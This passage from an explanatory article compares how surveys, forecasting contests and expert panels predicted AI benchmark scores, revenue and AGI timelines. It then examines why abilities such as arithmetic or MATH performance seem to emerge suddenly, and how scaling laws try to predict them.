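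Three of the nine milestones had already been reached before the survey began. The AI Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the median forecast for that milestone in the 2022 survey was 2027. The respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, but they did no better on five milestones that Alexander's judges said ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed. Their forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years.

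Alexander's explanation is that people often give a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. If respondents did only this, every forecast date would have been six years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one. If they had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new, the forecasts wouldn't have changed. The median shift was three years, so he places the respondents about halfway between these two cases.

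Alexander's tables contain another sign of rough guessing. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. Round-number forecasts can still be useful, but a hit or miss by a year or two is very weak evidence about the researchers' skill. The 2022 answers also ranked the tasks poorly. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected order and the order in which AI managed them at only 0.1 to 0.2.

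### Every task and every job

The surveys' most quoted result is the date for high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asked other respondents about the full automation of labour, which means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply. The medians are decades apart:

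| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The order makes no sense if people take the definitions literally. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. For any year *t*, then,

$$P(\text{every occupation by } t) \ge P(\text{every task by } t)$$

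The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group's two medians can't both be right.

The 2024 survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio. One possible cause is that the question about every occupation came after a list of specific jobs, which may have made respondents think of work that seems especially hard to automate. In 2016, the median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had gone to university. This was longer than the 45 years for every task, even though those tasks include AI research. Respondents may also have thought about whether society would allow machines to do a job, although the definition covers only whether someone could build them.

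Forecasts also varied widely with where researchers had studied as undergraduates. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. But wording doesn't always have such a strong effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a 2023 question about outcomes similar to human extinction received similar answers, with a median of 10% for one version and 5% for the rest.

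Surveys with easier definitions tend to give earlier dates. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the overall median was 2040. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from late 2019, asked about "every or almost every task" and found 2060. These definitions are easy to mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) pairs the AI Impacts date for every task with a definition close to Müller and Bostrom's easier one, which makes the AI Impacts respondents look more cautious than they were.

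Someone who quotes only 2042 from the latest survey has therefore picked one wording over another that gives 2098. The contradiction doesn't show which date is closer to the truth, because respondents could resolve it by changing either one. Experts' track record doesn't help much either, because they have none on human-level AI itself, according to the 2026 review, and the milestones whose forecast dates have passed are much smaller tasks.

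Changes between surveys that used the same wording are more informative. From 2022 to 2024, the expected wait until machines could do every task fell from 38 years to 18, and the wait for every occupation fell from 142 to 74. Both waits roughly halved, although the forecast date moved 18 years earlier for tasks and 66 years earlier for occupations. The answers to the two questions are therefore much closer on the proportional shift in expectations after ChatGPT than on when machines will be able to do everything. The surveys drew on different groups of researchers, so part of the shift could reflect who answered.

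## What forecasting contests predicted

AI Impacts asked researchers about tasks that are often hard to grade. Forecasting contests avoid much of this problem because organizers choose something that people will measure anyway, such as the best score on a benchmark by a fixed date. Participants then assign probabilities to the possible results, and many contests pay them for accuracy. In several contests on AI since 2019, participants mostly underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated many other things.

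### Two benchmarks and a deadline

In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The participants used Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate predictions. Two of the benchmarks tested language models, and Steinhardt's student Dan Hendrycks had led the work on both.

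The MATH benchmark contains problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and the solver has to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on 20 sample problems, with an hour and no calculator. The best model scored about 7% when MATH came out in early 2021. The benchmark's designers found that larger models did only slightly better, and concluded that substantial progress would need new methods.

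MMLU covers far more subjects, with multiple-choice questions from exams that range from high school to professional level. Guessing scores about 25%, GPT-3 scored 44%, and the designers estimated expert performance at 89.8%.

For June 2022, the Hypermind forecasters predicted scores of about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50% and 68%. As Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence, they had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH, and had also considered the MMLU result very unlikely. Their forecasts were closer on the two computer-vision benchmarks, slightly too low for recognizing actions in videos and slightly too high for classifying images altered to fool the model.

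Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If those intervals had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5%.

The whole jump on MATH came from one paper. On 29 June 2022, the day before the deadline, Google researchers presented Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. It worked through each problem many times and gave the answer it had reached most often. The best published score until then was about 7%, so the forecast of 13% would have looked too optimistic if the deadline had been two days earlier. However, the Minerva paper also mentions an earlier unpublished result of around 20%.

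The contest's design may explain some of the forecasters' error. Prizes came to roughly $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which faced no such limit. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50%, a level AI reached in 2022.

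Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. After the Hypermind forecasters predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, he wrote that he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%.

### Steinhardt's own forecasts

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts of the best scores on MATH and MMLU by the end of June 2023. The best scores by that date were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had given a 41% chance to a MATH score of 69.6% or lower and a 66% chance to an MMLU score of 86.4% or lower.

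Over many questions, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles of a calibrated forecaster's predictions. Two outcomes are too few to check this. Both would land between the 25th and 75th percentiles a quarter of the time for a calibrated forecaster, and more often for someone whose ranges were much too wide.

Steinhardt's written reasoning adds some evidence of skill. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement, such as better prompts and more training on mathematics, and thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine. The actual gain was about 18 points. He estimated that GPT-4 gained 11 points from being a larger and better-trained model and another 8 from training on step-by-step solutions with correct answers, which its developers had done only to make the format consistent. It lost about a point because it had less math-specific training than Minerva.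 He had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data, but he got most of the other sources right.

The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time and badly on MMLU. In July 2022, their median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. One participant suggested in a comment that showing the current score on the page may have led poorly informed forecasters to predict something close to it.

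Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus community first, slightly ahead of himself. Next came the AI experts and then the superforecasters from a separate tournament held in 2022, and Hypermind came last. (Superforecasters are people selected for their unusually accurate forecasting records.) *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* relays much of this ranking, but there is little evidence for it. The ranking rests on two benchmarks, and the tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus.

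The Metaculus community gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, a level that results should exceed only 5% of the time. For the AI experts, the figure was 30%.

The order surprised Steinhardt. A year earlier, hallway conversations had led him to think that AI researchers were underestimating progress even more than professional forecasters were. He suspects that researchers do better when they have to write down probabilities, though those who register a forecast may also be better informed.

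### Superforecasters and experts in the same tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered up to 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The institute later scored the 38 questions that had known answers, as its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes.

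On four measures of AI progress, participants had given these probabilities to the outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
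| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. A better general-purpose model tends to make all four outcomes more likely, so the misses in the table are closer to one or two large errors than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about one in 500.

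The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were even further off. Steinhardt notes that their initial 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50%. Some probably answered before they knew about Minerva's result, which gives experts who follow the field an advantage. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage.

Discussion didn't always lead to better-informed forecasts. Experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A reader of Planned Obsolescence found that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. The forecasting question is still open, but Cotra called the prediction baffling because she expected a billion-dollar run by 2025.

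Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, partly because both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

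The experts may expect faster technological change in general than the superforecasters do, which helped their AI forecasts and hurt their climate forecasts. If so, their better AI forecasts are weaker evidence of insight into AI than they appear.

Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also did surprisingly well. On average, individual participants beat neither. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

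The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose long-term views to trust, but participants who scored well were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than the others. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave a 9% chance.

### A tournament in which the errors cancelled

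The Metaculus community did well on Steinhardt's two benchmarks, but its record on a larger set of questions is less impressive. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

To look for bias, he noted the percentile at which each result fell in the community's forecast. If the forecasts had systematically been too low, the results would have bunched up at high percentiles. Over all the questions they were spread about evenly, so he found no overall bias. But the picture changed when he separated the types of question:

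| Type of question | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Best scores on benchmarks | Forecasts too low |
| Computing power and its price | Forecasts too high |
| Number of research papers | Forecasts too high |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | Slightly too high, but compatible with no bias |

Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, much as they had in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. This may mean that AI advances quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Prieto has doubts about this reading, because some of the other measures have little to do with AI progress. One set of questions concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Paper counts over six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after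 it.

Prieto also measured accuracy with a logarithmic score. Such a score can be written as

$$\text{score} = \log \frac{f(x)}{u}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result and *u* is the density if every value in the allowed range had been equally likely. Zero therefore means no better than chance. The community averaged 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 on all Metaculus questions with a numerical answer. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than chance.

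Forecasts that were too high were often far too high. When a result fell below the median forecast, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, only one in five of these results would have been below the 10th percentile. The community was therefore overconfident, as well as wrong about the direction on particular topics.

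Forecasts were about as accurate for questions that resolved within a year as for those that took around two, and accuracy didn't improve with the number of forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto suspects that 25 is already enough to get most of the benefit of averaging.

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that asked what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results in a joint post with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. Almost three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less.

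They also expected unusually fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would have extremely bad consequences. The public, or AI researchers in general, would probably have given quite different forecasts.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
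| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixes to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
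| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks. That conclusion is a little generous, because Epoch AI reached it before correcting the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%. On the final numbers, the median forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, clearly too low on two, and too high on one.

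The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because the accurate overall median depended on people who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey. People who answered earlier were far too pessimistic. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), o3's score of about 24% was already higher than their median forecast for the end of 2025.

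Some errors came partly from the survey. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, which would have given a forecast of 72% from the correct starting value and halved the error. Many also assumed that companies would hide high scores on a cybersecurity test to avoid attention.

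On SWE-bench, some respondents started from o3's reported 71.7% and expected scores to climb quickly towards the maximum. AI Digest didn't count that score because it understood the figure to be the best of five attempts, and it gives 62% as the record in December 2024. The flawed tests that OpenAI later found probably also kept scores down.

Respondents made their largest error on revenue, which they underestimated. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it relied on an August figure for OpenAI, and the correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the starting figure, or about $22 billion from the correct base, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even people who expected human-level AI within five years hadn't expected customers to spend so much so soon. But they overestimated how many Americans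 would come to see technology as the country's main problem, some because they expected AI to take many jobs that year.

The respondents also forecast OpenAI's risk ratings. They gave a 60% chance that a model would reach "medium" on cybersecurity, 65% that one would reach "medium" on autonomy and 30% that one would reach "high" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened and calls the 30% an underestimate, but that outcome is weak evidence of a mistake, because events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. In spring 2025, AI Digest had said that it wouldn't be able to resolve the weapons question because OpenAI had changed its categories.

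Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. People who make the same forecast for next year's scores can disagree about how much those scores matter.

### AI 2027 ran ahead of events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and soon build systems far more capable than people. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months.

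| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June | October |
| AI's boost to AI research | Rising through the year | Behind the scenario |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where the scenario did well. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace rises to 75% and the median to 84%. The writers prefer to average by category because they learn less about what AI can do from computing power. That is reasonable, but they are evaluating their own predictions.

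The forecast for METR's time horizons is harder to grade because the original graph contained an error. The 80% horizon grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the team's model that reached the scenario's milestones on schedule.

The AI Futures Project also judges most of its descriptive predictions to be on track, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Descriptive predictions are easier to satisfy than numerical ones, and some of these described things that were already true. One clear miss was the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the team now estimates at zero to two.

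If the 65% pace continued, the scenario's rapid advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the advance to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Its members lengthened their timelines during 2025, and the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that they have since shortened them slightly.

### The 2026 expert panel

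The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which follows AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. The panel's first results suggest that forecasters are still underestimating progress on benchmarks. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicts that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, will be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

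GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score had already reached the median forecast for 2030 and was more than double the median forecast for 2026. The benchmark adds new problems regularly, so later scores could fall, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. The panelists' forecasts varied a lot, so some were probably much closer.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI, meaning AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median chance of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Superforecasters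 had been the more sceptical group in the earlier tournament. Three years is a small difference on such a long timescale, but it suggests that the old gap between the groups has narrowed or disappeared.

Asking what panelists will agree on is slightly different from asking whether AGI will exist, because the panel could be slow to recognize AGI or declare it too soon. Readers have confused the two kinds of question before. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected how it had reported an earlier question of this type, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

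The panel also forecast METR's time horizons. Those forecasts may be hard to score because the leading models had already reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure reliably.

### Who erred, and in which direction

| Forecasters | Expected too little | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021–2022 | MATH in the first year; MMLU in both years | Resistance to altered images |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad | Green hydrogen and carbon capture |
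| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | The same AI results, but by less | The same climate technologies, by more |
| Metaculus, 2019 tournament | Benchmark scores | Computing power and paper counts |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench, OSWorld and revenue | SWE-bench Verified and public concern |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | OpenAI's revenue, slightly | SWE-bench Verified, company value and AI's boost to research |
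| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro | No scored examples yet |

The most common error was underestimating benchmark scores, and nearly every group made it. The main exception was SWE-bench Verified, where two groups that expected rapid progress both overestimated scores, at least partly because the test was faulty.

Outside benchmarks, forecasters erred in both directions. Paper counts and public concern grew more slowly than they expected, while revenue grew faster than even very bullish respondents predicted. The revenue result contradicts a rule that benchmarks outpace forecasts while real-world effects lag behind them, and revenue is one of the clearest measures of whether people find AI useful.

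Benchmark forecasts for 2025 may have been much better partly because forecasters had learned from 2022, but the people and the conditions also changed. Steinhardt's first forecasters were generalists who had seen very few results on MATH. AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast, and many answered after o3 had already revealed much of the coming year's progress. LEAP should give better evidence of learning because it puts questions to the same panel for three years.

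## Why new abilities can seem to arrive suddenly

Forecasters had little warning of Minerva's jump on MATH, because published scores had barely moved until then. But a system can improve while its score stays flat. If a task has many steps and counts only when all of them succeed, a system can get steadily better at the steps for a long time before it completes the whole task more than occasionally.

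### Thirteen steps in a row

Take a task with thirteen steps, the number into which Faldor and colleagues divided the route to Minecraft's Ender Dragon. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of completing each step, and success on one step doesn't affect the others. Its chance of completing the whole task is

$$P = p^{13}$$

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
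| 50% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 1% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 98% | 77% |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% is a large improvement, but in a hundred attempts it would produce about one finished task instead of none. Raising it from 90% to 98% is a smaller improvement, yet it triples the overall success rate. Someone who counts only finished tasks would conclude that the system barely improved for years and then improved suddenly.

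The biggest thing this model leaves out is the ability to retry after a failure. If the system gets up to *r* attempts at each step, its chance becomes

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^r\right)^{13}$$

If each attempt at a step succeeds 70% of the time, the system completes the whole task 1% of the time with one attempt per step, 29% with two and 70% with three. A harness that lets a model check its work and try again can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly, even if the model hasn't changed. The Gemini agents, for example, reached the dragon after dying 605 times.

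The formula for retries tends to overestimate the chance of success because it assumes that the system notices each failure, that a failure loses only time, and that every new attempt has the same chance as the last. A system that keeps repeating the same mistake, as the Gemini agents did for hours in the End, gains little from trying again.

The steps in a real task also differ in difficulty. If twelve steps succeed 99% of the time and the last only 10%, the overall rate is 9%, and further progress depends almost entirely on that one step. Successes can also cluster, because the same knowledge helps with many steps. In the extreme case, a system with a 70% success rate per step would complete either all thirteen steps or none, so it would finish the task 70% of the time instead of 1%. The calculation shows how steady progress can look abrupt, but it can't predict the success rate on a real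 task without much more information.

### Predictable on average, unpredictable in particular

Researchers noticed similar jumps as language models grew. They measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is lower when the model gives the real next token a higher probability:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that a language model's average error in predicting text falls very predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters, while performance on a single task can jump unpredictably. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter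 version got 8% right and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly while a new ability appears suddenly, because any one task makes up a tiny share of the text. If sums account for one token in a million and a model's loss on them falls from 5 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.000005, which is too little to see on a chart. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a larger model will be better overall, and invest accordingly, without knowing which new abilities it will have. Ganguli and colleagues were especially concerned that some of these abilities could be harmful.

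A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called these jumps emergent abilities. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would miss it. The paper collects dozens of examples, including Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the proposed change of design. A forecaster would have been wrong to extrapolate from GPT-3's flat results or to accept its developers' explanation for them.

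Wei and colleagues accepted that the model size needed for an ability could fall, for instance with better training data. They also warned that scoring only exact answers can hide gradual improvement, a point that became central to the debate.

### Does the scoring create the jump?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only if all *L* tokens are right, then

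$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

The arithmetic is the same as for the thirteen steps. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, but the formula roughly reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

GPT-3's results on sums show how much the scoring method can matter. If each answer had three independent digits, getting under 1%, then 8%, then 80% of whole answers right would correspond to getting under 22%, then 43%, then 93% of the digits right. Scored by digit, the ability no longer seems to arrive suddenly, although the improvement is still steep.

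Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems, since a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. With enough problems, even the small models scored above chance when only fully correct answers counted.

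Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed in it appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple choice. For the LaMDA family of models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some of the published examples of emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but they don't claim that language models can't have such abilities.

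Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offer one of the more detailed replies. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared their scores at each level of loss. On the MMLU exam questions, models of every size stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The probability that models gave to the correct option also began to rise around that point, although this measure has no all-or-nothing threshold.

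The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the model got better at the task. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets a better Brier score, on average, than one that confidently picks an option at random, even though neither is better at identifying the right answer. This argument also somewhat weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence from LaMDA.

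There is also evidence that models can learn abruptly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting values. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The timing of the jump varied from run to run, but larger models usually learned the task earlier, and some of the smallest never did.

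The jumps coincided with changes in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version could do much of the task too. This is good evidence of a real change, because the measure was a probability rather than a pass or fail. But these are tiny models and very simple tasks, so leading models may not learn bookkeeping the same way.

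Baherwani and colleagues' result is also consistent with smooth averages. If a model learns thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, its average performance will rise gradually. The timing may still be predictable even when the starting point is random. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports successfully forecasting when induction heads, the parts of a model that continue repeated patterns, would appear in individual training runs. Predicting when a model will be able to write a good legal brief is still much harder.

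All-or-nothing scores make progress look more sudden than it is, but they are often the right way to judge whether a system is useful. For example, a bank can't use an account balance with one of its four digits wrong. Forecasters can use the all-or-nothing score to define the event they are predicting, and a more gradual measure, such as the number of correct steps, to anticipate it.

### Predicting a score before training the model

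If a jump is partly predictable, developers should be able to estimate a large model's score from the scores of smaller models. Recent attempts have had mixed results.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, or stayed flat before jumping. The pattern could also change with the set-up. The trend for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, was irregular in one study and clean in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other things. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques could overcome some of these problems.

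At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results with a simple formula:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *Q* is the share of correct answers, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to each benchmark. Suppose ten times as much computing power halves the left-hand side. Each tenfold increase then replaces the score with its square root, so a score of 1% rises to 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75%. The score seems to take off in the middle even though every step follows the same formula.

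On twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing as the models used for the fit. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. However, the team fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it doesn't help much with abilities that small models don't show at all.

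*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the histories of openly available models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But the network extends a series of scores, so it also needs part of the trend as input. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) argues more broadly that most methods need either a family of models of different sizes or benchmark scores already well above the minimum.

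van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful information from models that score near zero:

1. They give small models the test problems along with hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some of the words hidden.
2. They vary the size of the hint. Even weak models solve some problems with a large enough hint, and their scores rise smoothly as it grows.
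3. They fit a single curve to the scores, with model size and hint size as its inputs.
4. They use the curve to predict what a larger model will score without any hint.

Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, this method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most impressive case, it predicted a model's 25.9% score on GSM8K to within 3 points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of that model's computing power, while a standard curve missed by 13 points. That case used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solutions influenced each word of the answer. Such help may not exist for a task that no current model can do. The larger models also already existed, so this was a test on known results, not a forecast registered in advance.

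All these methods predict the results of scaling up a known recipe. Minerva's jump came partly from changes to the recipe, so a curve fitted to the earlier models would not have predicted it.

Such a curve also can't predict when someone will build a system and release it. The 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* attributes much of the unevenness in AI progress to chance, because few people combine the necessary parts and finish a project, and companies cancel many projects or withhold the results. It predicts that most of the things people imagine will happen within 10 to 20 years, but not within two.

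The essay also predicted that the largest companies would be too worried about bad publicity to give people direct access to their models. A later note calls this the essay's most important mistake, because ChatGPT's success pushed those companies to provide that access. OpenAI had described InstructGPT months before ChatGPT's release, so the ability that seemed new to the public largely existed already, and ChatGPT made it easy to use through a website.

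### Has progress as a whole been sudden?

Single benchmarks can't answer this, because each one covers only a limited range of difficulty. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many of them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare people who took different exams. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty. In the version that Epoch AI uses for a related mathematics index, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

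$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* determines how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. As a summary page titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method works even if many models haven't taken many of the tests.

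The formula gives another reason why steady progress can look sudden. If *a* is 1 and a model's ability rises at a constant rate from three units below a question's difficulty to three units above it, its chance of success goes from 5% to 95%, with just over half of that increase in the middle third of the period. Scores on the benchmark then level off near the maximum, and people turn to a harder one where scores are just starting to climb.

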